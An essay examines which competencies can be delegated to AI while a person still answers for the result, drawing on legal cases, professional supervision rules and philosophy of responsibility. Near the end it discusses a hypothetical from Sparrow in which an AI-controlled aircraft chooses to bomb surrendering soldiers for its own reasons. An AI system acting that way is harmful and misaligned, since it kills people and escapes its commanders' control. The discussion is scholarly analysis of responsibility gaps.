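# Which human competencies can be separated from accountability and which cannot

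## What it means to hand over a task and still answer for it

Delegation means giving another person or a machine a task, or the authority to make a decision, that would otherwise be yours. A solicitor files papers that a paralegal drafted, a surgeon lets a trainee close a wound, and a commander answers for a strike that a subordinate carried out. The person who delegates usually remains accountable, which means that someone with the right to do so can demand that they explain what happened and bear consequences for it. Software now drafts, sorts, diagnoses and recommends, but it is not accountable to anyone in this sense. Which kinds of work can a person delegate to it and still properly answer for?

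The best-known reply is a page that circulates online as an IBM training slide from 1979. Its first line is "A computer can never be held accountable", and its conclusion is that "a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a Twitter user who was apparently the first to post it, in February 2017. The user said that it came from internal training in 1979 and later reported that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, calls the slogan "hard to definitively track down". It now appears on IBM's own website, where Bonderud, in *AI decision-making*, credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" and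 answers "Maybe" when asking whether AI should make management decisions. The date and the link to IBM therefore depend mostly on one person's account, and there is no evidence that the page was ever IBM policy.

The argument that computers should not make decisions because nobody can hold them accountable is missing a premise, namely that whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. Ordinary delegation seems to contradict that premise, since managers regularly answer for decisions their subordinates made.

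But subordinates can be held accountable too, and the rules for delegating to them rely on this. Under *Delegation and referral*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, a doctor who delegates care is accountable for the decision to delegate, the instructions, steps to keep the patient safe and, as the responsible consultant, the patient's overall management. The colleague who accepts the task, rather than the doctor, is accountable for how it is then carried out, including any failure to act. If software does the task instead, nobody is accountable for that part unless the doctor or someone else takes it on. So human delegation shows that one person can make a decision and another can answer for it, but mostly in settings where the person who decided could also have answered for it.

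### Skill, authority, answerability and liability

In everyday speech, people treat four different things here as one, and a small example helps to distinguish them. After a hospital doctor sees a patient, software that recorded the consultation drafts a letter to the patient's general practitioner, and the doctor signs it.

Skill here means the ability to write a good letter, and the software may well be better at this than a doctor at the end of a long clinic. A competency is any ability of this kind, whether a person or software has it.

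Authority is permission to commit. The general practitioner will change a prescription based on the letter because a doctor issued it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, distinguishes authority from accountability and notes that a person may have authority but little information, supply expertise without any authority, or have to answer for a process whose design they cannot change. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies to AI the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. The letter-writing software has a little real authority because it determines which of the patient's complaints the letter includes.

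Answerability is owing reasons for what was done, and liability is paying, or being punished or disciplined. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on the criminal law, illustrates the difference with a damaged car. You come home to find your parked car smashed, and I tell you that I drove into it. You may not blame me yet, but you may expect an explanation and criticise me if I shrug and walk off. Swerving to avoid a small boy would clear me, but swerving to avoid a snail would leave me liable to blame. Answerability creates a presumption of liability, which a good enough answer defeats. If I say "it was Jones who drove into your car", I deny that I have anything to answer for. A doctor who responds to a complaint with "the software wrote it" is attempting the same denial, and much of the dispute over AI and delegation is about when it should succeed.

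Legislators sometimes separate answerability from liability on purpose. Under the United Kingdom's Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper has to answer in court once the prosecution proves that she sold unsafe food, even if no one has shown that she was careless. She escapes conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. A similar rule for the letter would require the doctor to account for any error in it, and would accept a careful check as a sufficient answer.

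Handing over a task and answering for it both require a second party. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) surveys several fields and reports a "minimal consensus" that accountability means answering to those with a legitimate claim, applies to agents who perform tasks for others, and concerns what those agents have already done. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives three tests: whether the forum, meaning whoever may call the agent to account, can request information from the agent, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. For the doctor's letter, the forum might be the patient, the hospital, the GMC or a court, and each would want something different from the doctor. Kun judges that too much of today's AI fails all three tests.

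Checking work does not settle who is responsible for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats ease of verification as one of the main features of a task. Under this proposal, a mathematical proof that a program can check permits "trustless" delegation, while open-ended research needs a trusted delegate or expensive oversight. The proposal also stresses that delegation is more than dividing a job into pieces, because it assigns authority and responsibility. According to *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a customer can verify an output and still be unable to pass on responsibility for it, typically where professional, regulatory or fiduciary duties attach to the actor and not to the task. Checking the letter therefore establishes that it is accurate but does not change who must answer to the patient for it.

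### What accountability is for

Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, rejects the slide's first line, arguing that punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour and that people have far better ways to improve a computer's. Engineers can watch everything a machine does, withdraw it from service and rewrite it, which would be monstrous treatment for a human employee. This argument would mostly answer the slide if better behaviour were all that anyone wanted from accountability. But people ask for at least four things when something goes wrong, and some are easier than others to transfer from one party to another. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) collects much the same list from the philosophical literature: explaining, compensating, preventing and punishing.

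Someone else can take over part of the explaining. An engineer with good logs may be able to tell a patient which recording the software used and where the wrong dose came from. Reasons are harder for someone else to give. One reader objected under Masley's post that a human driver's account of an accident, even with a patchy memory, is grounded in thinking that did occur, whereas an AI's account would be a plausible story unconnected to its actual computation. That is too strong if a system's records do reveal something of how it reached its output, but the reader is right to distinguish producing an explanation from producing a true one.

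Compensation is the easiest to transfer, because the money is worth the same whoever pays it. An employer, an insurer or a public fund can compensate a patient without having done anything wrong. An AI system that cannot hold funds cannot pay, but someone else can pay on its behalf. Da Silva reports a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that another party should accept strict liability (liability without fault) for harm caused by an AI that cannot itself be responsible.

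Masley's argument is strongest on deterrence, but it is also incomplete there. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes a scientist running jobs on a shared computing system, who takes care partly because her actions can affect her own future. Her accountability makes the delegation more reliable before anything goes wrong. With an autonomous system, "the response happens around the system", through the people who restrict or repair it, and outside the process that chose the action. Masley is right that repair can be more thorough than punishment, but someone still has to notice the fault and want to pay for the repair. In Masley's example, a Waymo self-driving car that ran over a cat in San Francisco, the motive is the company's fear of bad publicity. Deterrence here acts on the company instead of the car, so it works only as well as the company's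 incentives do.

Condemnation is the part of accountability that is hardest to transfer. A criminal conviction imposes a burden and also censures the person as a wrongdoer. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* argues that justice requires both that people have a fair opportunity to avoid the burden and that only those who deserve the censure receive it. An insurer can therefore take over a doctor's damages but not the doctor's guilt. Da Silva cites the philosopher David Enoch's view that nobody can choose to accept blame, and observes that making a blameless party pay may still leave no one responsible. People disagree about how much this matters. After a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned, the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts imposed no penalty that seemed to match. Safer ferries would make up for that if accountability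 matters only as a means to prevention, but not if wrongdoing itself calls for censure.

### Control and knowledge

Condemnation does not transfer with a task, because blame has conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually recognise two, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over the act and known enough about it. Suppose I break your Ming vase. I caused the breakage, but I am not to blame if a child ran down the hall and knocked me into the vase, because I lacked control, or if you had just put it behind the door I opened, because I didn't know it was there.

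The knowledge condition is the more difficult of the two for anyone who signs for work they did not do. The encyclopedia entry divides it into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. A doctor who signs the letter without reading it knows that she is sending a letter but not that it doubles a dose.

However, ignorance does not always excuse. In the entry's example, John, who works at a fitness centre, presses what he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button, most philosophers would trace the blame back to that earlier lapse, which Holly Smith calls a "benighting act". Signing something without reading it looks like a clear example of such an act.

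Philosophers disagree about when John is to blame for skipping the booklet. Some, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that he must have been conscious at the time that skipping it was wrong, or else be to blame for his ignorance, which raises the same question about whatever caused it. By this standard, a doctor who thinks "I ought to read this" and signs anyway is culpable, but a doctor who no longer thinks of checking after five hundred accurate letters may not be. Opponents reply that knowledge a person has without attending to it is often enough for blame, since otherwise people could escape blame by not thinking about what they do. Professional rules are closer to the opponents' view. The GMC's *Annex* of extracts from its core guidance requires doctors to take reasonable steps to check that the information they communicate is accurate, and makes no exception for those who didn't think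 to check.

### Separable competencies

A competency is separable when a person can delegate it to something that is not accountable, and others can still properly hold a person accountable for the result. The word "properly" matters because a rule can name someone to answer for anything. A competency is formally separable if the rules let a person sign for the work, and substantively separable if that person can give true reasons for it.

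Clinical letters and notes passed the formal test long before AI. The Medical Defence Union, which supports doctors facing complaints and claims, tells them in *Effective record keeping* (2024) to review and sign notes that a third party has transcribed from dictation before the notes enter the record. The ordinary letter also passes the substantive test, because the doctor was in the room, can compare the draft with what she heard and decided, and can explain each recommendation.

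Hill describes how work can pass the formal test and fail the substantive one without anybody making an obvious mistake. An analyst writes, with moderate confidence, that option A performs best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a few rounds of summary, the executive reads only that analysis identifies option A as optimal. When she approves it, she commits the organisation without having seen the conditions on which the finding depends. Hill calls this a "formation–authorisation gap" and argues that a signature authorises an action only if the signer has access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action.

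Hill offers a theory with propositions for others to test and reports no measurements. The theory is useful mainly because people could meet its standard, which doesn't require anyone to reconstruct every operation of a model. An opaque system may leave only a small gap if it comes with good evidence of its reliability and limits. A fully explainable one may still leave a large gap if its caveats are lost before they reach the executive. The executive can also answer at the level of policy. If she approved the thresholds by which a system handles thousands of routine transactions, she must give reasons for those thresholds and for how the organisation treats exceptions, but she doesn't need her own reasons for each transaction.

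Separation can fail in three ways, and small changes to the doctor's letter produce each of them.

Sometimes nobody can answer for a harm. Suppose the software has also read twenty years of the patient's records and adds a line advising her to stop a drug, and the advice harms her. The doctor made every check one could reasonably ask for and found nothing wrong. Neither the doctor nor the manufacturer can explain why the line appeared, and neither could have foreseen it. The patient has a grievance but nobody she can fairly hold responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

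Sometimes the wrong person is held accountable. The hospital allows the doctor ninety seconds for each letter, the system automatically sends drafts under her name at the end of the day, and managers have ignored her complaints about both. When an error gets through, the hospital disciplines her, even though someone else controlled how the letters went out. She is what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because she takes the blame for a system she could barely influence.

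Some tasks must be done in person by whoever answers for them. Suppose software drafts a doctor's letter stating that the doctor has examined a patient and considers her unfit for work. The software inferred this from the records, and the doctor never examined her. Even if everything the letter says about the patient's health is correct, no harm follows, and the doctor is willing to answer for all of it, the letter is still a false certificate. Proofreading could not have fixed it, because the reader was relying on an examination that did not take place.

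There are four views on how common these failures are and what to do about them. The most permissive is that any task can go to a machine as long as a person or firm remains responsible for it, as law firms already are for their juniors' work. The second is that nobody can really answer for what they could neither understand nor control, whatever they have signed. The third is that only certain acts, perhaps passing sentence or obtaining a patient's consent, must be performed by the person who answers for them, because they lose their point otherwise. The fourth is that the one who answers need not be an individual, and could be a company, an insurer or eventually the machine itself.

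## The view that any task can be delegated if someone keeps responsibility

Supporters of this view start from how professions and governments already work. A minister never sees most of the decisions made in her name, and a busy solicitor has not typed most of the letters on her files. Whoever holds the role is accountable for the work, no matter who did it. Christopher Veal, a barrister writing for Pump Court Chambers (2026), summarises the English rule for court work: "Litigation tasks may be delegated; responsibility may not." On this view, drafting, sorting and even deciding can all be delegated to a person or a machine, provided someone remains responsible.

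English judges recently had to decide how far this idea goes, in a case that began with an unpaid legal bill.

### Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys

According to the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026), the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys billed Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart more than £50,000, which they refused to pay. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Goldsmith Bowers started a claim through the courts' online system, and an employee, Peter Middleton, signed the particulars of claim as "Head of Commercial Litigation". Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, noticed that Middleton had no practising certificate. He had been suspended from practice as a solicitor in 2008, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) had since allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under supervision.

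This mattered because the Legal Services Act 2007 lets only authorised or exempt people "carry on" the conduct of litigation, which means starting, pursuing or defending court proceedings and taking formal steps such as serving documents. Anyone else who carries it on commits a crime, unless they did not know and could not reasonably have known that they were doing so. Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director at Goldsmith Bowers, gave evidence that the case was his and that Middleton was supporting him. The two spoke regularly about individual cases and met monthly to discuss Middleton's work.

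In September 2025 the High Court held that an employee like Middleton may support a solicitor who is conducting litigation but may not conduct it himself, even under the solicitor's supervision. The SRA and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, had both argued for this distinction, although the SRA had told Goldsmith Bowers nine months earlier that Middleton had done nothing wrong. The judge did not decide whether Middleton had only been supporting Ashall.

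The ruling implied that many firms had been committing offences for years, because experienced clerks routinely issue simple debt and injury claims. It also upset law centres, which are charities that give free legal help and may have five caseworkers for each solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) appealed. Most of its members have no authorisation of their own to litigate.

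On 31 March 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, divided the statutory phrase in two. "Conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, and "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. So if a clerk issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, the clerk does the task but the solicitor carries on the litigation, even if she never handled the form.

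Two old cases supported this view by showing that the law had long let unqualified people do work for solicitors while holding the solicitors responsible. In 1883 the House of Lords held that stationers who took wills to the probate registry for solicitors broke no law, because every application was made on behalf of a real solicitor. In 1940 it ordered a solicitor named Elman to pay costs personally over litigation he had left to an unqualified clerk, even though Elman was sometimes away from the office for weeks.

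CILEX's best argument relied on a concession by its opponents. The Law Society first insisted that a solicitor must approve every claim form before it goes out, even when a deadline is about to expire and nobody can reach the solicitor. The SRA then accepted that staff following detailed flow charts could issue simple debt claims that no solicitor had seen, and the Law Society later agreed. CILEX replied that if a clerk may start proceedings without a solicitor's knowledge, the reason the clerk is not "carrying on" the litigation must be that the solicitor is still responsible for it. The SRA explained instead that the flow chart already contains the solicitor's professional judgment. That may be true of debt claims, but in saying so the SRA conceded that a person can exercise judgment over a case in advance and in general terms.

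The wording of the Act was harder to reconcile with CILEX's case. Parliament expressly exempted staff who do conveyancing and probate work under supervision, but not staff who do litigation. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the profession's regulators, thought this settled the matter and that "carry on" simply meant "do". Birss accepted that the omission could point that way, but thought it unsafe to draw conclusions about one activity from how the rules for another were drafted. This reply is not very strong by itself, and the long history of delegation seems to have mattered more to the decision. *Mazur* is therefore good evidence of what English lawyers have always done and answered for, but weaker evidence that the same arrangement would work with a different kind of delegate.

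### When responsibility is real

Birss held that an unauthorised person may perform "any tasks" within the conduct of litigation, but only if the solicitor really keeps responsibility for them. That includes formal responsibility for each step and the professional duties to act independently, keep up proper standards, serve the client's interests and be honest with the court. The solicitor must also properly direct, manage, supervise and control the delegated work. Some work will need a solicitor's approval beforehand, but for routine work, regular meetings and checking a sample of the work may be enough.

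Local Government Lawyer quoted the original judgment as holding that delegation was lawful "provided" that the solicitor made suitable arrangements for supervision. Birss later revised the sentence to require those arrangements "as a matter of regulation". The change appears to mean that a solicitor who supervises badly breaks her profession's rules but does not make her clerk guilty of a crime.

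Lady Justice Andrews agreed with Birss but warned that the unauthorised person must be "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If the solicitor has only lent her name, the person running the case commits an offence. CILEX had conceded that a solicitor can remain responsible for her staff's cases during a week's holiday but not during a year's sabbatical.

The court left the details of supervision to the regulators, and the SRA published new guidance, *Effective supervision*, on 12 June 2026. It allows a solicitor to show that she directed a case either by giving instructions for that case or by designing a standard process that sends anything unusual back to her. If she checks only a sample of someone's work, the sample should include files that the person did not choose.

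The SRA illustrates the standard with invented cases. A solicitor three years into her career may supervise a colleague with twenty years' experience, so the supervisor need not be the more skilled of the two. A solicitor with ten paralegals and her own caseload who looks at their work every few months is not supervising effectively. Checking a small sample is also inadequate where the work is varied and mistakes could seriously harm clients, and a firm that cannot check more has to hire more supervisors. In another case, paralegals keep using a template for advice on leases after the developer has changed the leases. The partner never checks the advice they send, nobody notices the error for more than five years, and a tribunal fines the firm £15,000.

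The guidance also limits what "any tasks" can mean. The SRA may act against unauthorised staff who take responsibility for a case, for example by making the substantive decisions or determining strategy. The Law Society's *Mazur and the conduct of litigation* advises firms to keep records showing that authorised people exercised responsibility for key formal steps and strategic decisions. So a solicitor can delegate every task in a lawsuit except directing it. Even on the most permissive view, the competency of supervising the work well enough to answer for it cannot be separated from accountability.

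### Ministers, American lawyers, doctors and engineers

Central government in the United Kingdom relies on a similar principle, named after the wartime case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Officials had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that the minister had not considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal replied that ministers have too many powers to exercise them all in person. The law treats a suitable official's decision under the minister's authority as the minister's own, apart from a few powers that a minister must exercise personally. The minister answers to Parliament for the official's decision. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, added that a minister would also have to answer to Parliament for giving an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

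The American Bar Association's model rule on non-lawyers, which most states have adopted in some form, is less strict on the person who delegates. Under Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own duties. She is responsible for the assistant's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. An assistant can therefore do something wrong without the lawyer having broken the rule. In 2012 the association changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and in 2024 its ethics committee applied the duty to generative AI.

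Under the General Medical Council's guidance, British doctors who delegate a task share responsibility for it with the colleague who accepts it. They must be confident that the colleague has the skill to do the task or will have enough supervision.

American engineers have the most demanding rule. An engineer who seals a set of plans confirms that she was in "responsible charge" of them, meaning she directly controlled and personally supervised the work. In general, she may not seal plans that others prepared without her direction, even if she checks them carefully afterwards. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings without taking part in the design does not count as responsible charge.

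An engineer who seals drawings can lose their licence over work left to others. In July 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed hanging the walkways differently, which doubled the load on some connections, and the engineering firm approved the change without calculating whether they would hold. The engineers argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Missouri's licensing authorities still revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and a state appeal court upheld the decision in 1988.

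These rules share several requirements. The person who delegates must have the power to do so, which is why someone who represents herself in an English court cannot pass the litigation to an unauthorised helper. The delegator must choose someone fit for the task, decide what the delegate may do and what must be referred back to her, and supervise closely enough to notice and stop problems. Someone else, such as a court, a licensing board or Parliament, must be able to demand an explanation from her and penalise her if it is inadequate.

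These principles differ most in how much the responsible person must know about each piece of work. The engineer must have taken part in it, the solicitor may have seen only a sample, and the minister may never have heard of it. The minister can know so little because her officials are accountable too. They can lose their jobs, and they have to give reasons when someone challenges a decision in court.

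### Does the reasoning extend to software?

Garfield.AI, an English firm that helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000, is the first AI-based law firm the SRA has authorised. Its founder, Philip Young, argued in response to the High Court's ruling in *Mazur* that software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he also said that a solicitor, then Young himself, checks each document before it goes out, and that he would hire more solicitors if there were too many to check. When the SRA authorised the firm, it made named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces.

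Young is probably right that software cannot commit the offence, but that doesn't establish that a solicitor is carrying on the litigation, which on the Court of Appeal's reading depends on direction, control and responsibility. That reading doesn't require the delegate to be human, so a solicitor who tells the software what to do and checks its documents should be in the same position as one who relies on a clerk. Her position may even be clearer, because a clerk might have taken over the case, whereas software cannot take over responsibility for anything.

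The difficulty arises when a solicitor is responsible in name only and software runs the case. A clerk who ran it would have assumed responsibility and could be prosecuted, but when software selects the next step, writes the pleading and files it, nobody has assumed responsibility. Datoo, who co-chairs the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, points out that the Act does not specify when a system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to determine the litigation. The SRA could still discipline the solicitor, but Lady Justice Andrews's warning is partly a threat to the clerk, and there is no clerk to threaten when software does the work.

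Supervision also changes when a firm delegates work to software instead of a person. The SRA expects people under supervision to raise problems in good time and admit when they need help, and expects supervisors to talk to them directly. A firm can build software that refers unusual cases to a solicitor, perhaps more consistently than tired staff would. But a paralegal takes care partly because she could lose her job, whereas with software the firm has to get the same care from testing and limits on what the system can do.

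Sampling also works differently with a program. If ten paralegals handle similar claims, a supervisor who reads one person's files learns little about the other nine. A program handles all its cases in much the same way, so a sample may be more informative about the rest. But a fault the sample misses may recur in every similar case, as the fault in the outdated lease template did, but much faster. The SRA's short section on AI requires human review, professional judgment and an authorised individual who keeps ultimate responsibility, but does not deal with any of this.

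English regulators are still working on the subject. New provisions on AI and supervision are set to join the statement of what solicitors must be competent to do, according to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026). Legal Futures' *LSB launches review to avoid another Mazur crisis* (2026) reported that the Legal Services Board opened a review of the five other activities that the Act reserves in November 2026.

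American administrative law may offer a better model than the supervision of clerks, because it deals with delegates who know more than their overseers. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that Congress must give an agency a principle to follow when it delegates power. Courts that cannot judge whether a technical decision was correct can still ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests treating AI systems similarly, perhaps with a person making the final decision on important matters such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The proposal is preliminary, and it depends on being able to tell an AI system's true reasons from plausible ones. Caputo is hopeful that research on the inner workings of models will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's motives.

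### Answering without being at fault

The professional rules establish that institutions hold people to account for delegated work. It is a separate moral question whether this is fair to someone who chose the delegate carefully, supervised properly and still ended up with a disaster. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that such a person does owe an answer. Under his principle of "strict moral answerability", you are morally answerable for a harm, even if you were not at fault, if you caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

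Kiener's main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every precaution but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. The driver caused the death, and all drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so both clauses apply. The child's parents may demand an explanation, and he owes them one. The explanation may be brief, perhaps only that he took care and could not have prevented the death, and if true, it clears him of blame. This makes strict answerability much milder than strict liability.

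The argument for the principle builds on the work of the legal philosopher John Gardner. Gardner holds that if you have good reason to take your children to the beach today and fail to do it, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Kiener applies this to the driver, whose precautions were meant to keep pedestrians safe but failed. If he shrugged and said that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the parents and hurt them further. Explaining himself and acknowledging his part in the death are therefore at least part of the next best thing he can do.

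Gardner's idea may not apply to the driver. The parent who missed the beach did not do what there was reason to do, but the driver took care. If his obligation required only care, he left nothing undone, and there is no next best thing for him to do. Kiener has to say that the obligation also had an aim, which the driver failed to achieve. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and offers it as the best explanation of why a shrug from the driver would be so wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. He holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's.

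Delegation is an easier case than the lorry example. A solicitor who hands claims to software has judged the software good enough and decided how often to check it. Even on Shoemaker's view, she can be answerable for those choices. Kiener's stricter principle is needed only when her choices were sound but harm still occurred.

Applied to AI, the principle makes many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres that grip less well in the wet. The software misclassifies a gap in the fog as a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and both Carol and Dan have to answer for it. Testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed may have to answer for it too. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance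 of responsibility where others see a gap. But this abundance is itself a problem, because calling everyone to account is impractical and picking out one or two people would be arbitrary.

Kiener (2022) had already argued in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system causes by declaring, before or after the event, that they take responsibility. Kiener responds in the later paper to the objection that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing, arguing that the volunteer was often answerable already, along with many others, and that by stepping forward she permits people to hold her to account without treating her unjustly. A solicitor's signature or an engineer's seal can work in the same way, by identifying which of the contributors agreed in advance to be answerable.

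In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens go further and propose that a person of high enough rank could write a "blank check" for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even if that agreement is her only link to the weapon's actions. As Kiener describes the proposal, a commander can and must accept liability to blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons under her command cause. This differs from the liability that military law already places on commanders for crimes they should have prevented.

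Kiener rejects the idea, with good reason. A commander can promise to explain, to resign or to accept a penalty, which may make her more careful about what she deploys. But if Enoch is right that nobody can choose to accept blame, she cannot make herself blameworthy by promising to accept it. Professional rules also don't let people take responsibility for just any work, since an engineer breaks them by sealing plans whose preparation she did not direct.

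### Is this responsibility in name only?

Critics reply that the arrangement is a fiction and that the person who signs is there to take the blame. Datoo compares a lawyer in that position to a fuse, which exists to fail when the system is under strain and does not direct the current. He argues that a lawyer who does not understand how a system reaches its outputs, or has no time to challenge them, is not really exercising professional judgment.

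People who defend the permissive view can accept nearly all of this, because their own rules already prohibit such arrangements. The solicitor on a year's sabbatical is not responsible in the sense the Court of Appeal required. A solicitor who sees the work of ten paralegals only every few months is not supervising them effectively, and an engineer who seals plans after reviewing them only at the end commits misconduct. Lankester, a solicitors' regulatory specialist, calls supervised delegation a "cornerstone" of litigation but insists in the same article that supervision must be more than box-ticking. These rules require someone to be responsible for the whole arrangement, as Hill's executive is for her thresholds. Breaking them can bring real penalties, since Elman had to pay the costs himself and Gillum lost his licence.

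Under this defence, a signature counts only if the signer can direct the work, notice mistakes and stop it. The view therefore no longer allows every task to be delegated to every system. A firm could not lawfully let software run a lawsuit that none of its solicitors had time to follow, even if one of them was willing to sign. Holders of the view also have to assume that competent people given adequate time notice a delegate's mistakes, which may be false for some kinds of work.

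The rules are weakest at detecting supervision that already exists only in name. In the SRA's invented lease case, the partner looked like a supervisor until clients complained, and even then she did not investigate. A firm that saves money by giving one solicitor too much to check may go years without a visible error, or longer if the software is good. The SRA can act on a serious failure of supervision that has harmed nobody, but it has to learn of the failure first. It therefore asks firms to record in advance why they chose their arrangements and how much they check, so that a solicitor who allows ninety seconds for each document has to justify that time before an error occurs.

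## The view that nobody can answer for what they cannot understand or control

The rules for supervised delegation assume that someone can direct the work, notice mistakes and stop the work if necessary. Supporters of the control view doubt that this is true of many machines, particularly those that learn. They argue that it is unfair to hold a person responsible for what a machine did if she could neither foresee nor prevent it, even if she signed for the result.

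### Machines that learn

The argument dates from 2004, when Andreas Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who should answer for machines that change their own behaviour. His first premise, a familiar one, is that responsibility requires control and knowledge. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has control. It describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it knows what to expect and is responsible for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

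The second premise is that learning machines break this arrangement, because nobody sets their behaviour before they go into use. Matthias's example is a group of lifts that learn by trial and error how people move around a tall office building. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, idle lifts should learn to wait there, and afterwards they should stop doing so. Because the lifts learn by trial and error, some mistakes are part of how they work and not a defect. Suppose a lift leaves an executive stranded for half an hour and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait.

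The third premise is that human supervision often cannot restore control, because the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images. A pathologist could check every diagnosis, but the program is for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. He concludes that neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control to deserve the blame. Since he also thinks society cannot do without such machines, he wants new moral and legal ways of dealing with the gap.

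The argument is weakest on prediction. In a footnote, Matthias dismisses statistical forecasts because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly does not rule out an error in any particular lift. That is true, but people often answer for risks they could predict only as rates. A manufacturer that knows how often its lifts strand people can explain why it considered that rate acceptable. Matthias allows that it might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning. So the manufacturer can answer for the decision to sell the lifts, even if nobody can answer for a particular person's wait.

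This may be enough for a missed meeting. Matthias notes that when a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars through no one's fault, society bears the cost and blames nobody. He has since put more emphasis on power. In a 2023 interview with The Irish Times, he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule", groups that hardly lack control.

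### Weapons that choose their targets

The need to hold someone responsible seems stronger for an unlawful killing than for a missed meeting. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so the case raises the question of whom a court should try for the aircraft's attack.

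The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. The more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices depend on what the programmers wrote. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft looks like a better candidate for blame, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the commander's orders influence that choice without determining it.

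The remaining candidate is the machine, which people could hold responsible only if they could punish it. Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if people could believe that it suffered and would feel that they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it.

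Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to answer for what they do. He adds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since otherwise the enemy is treated like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

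I would be too quick to let the commander off, however, and Sparrow's argument comes close to doing so.

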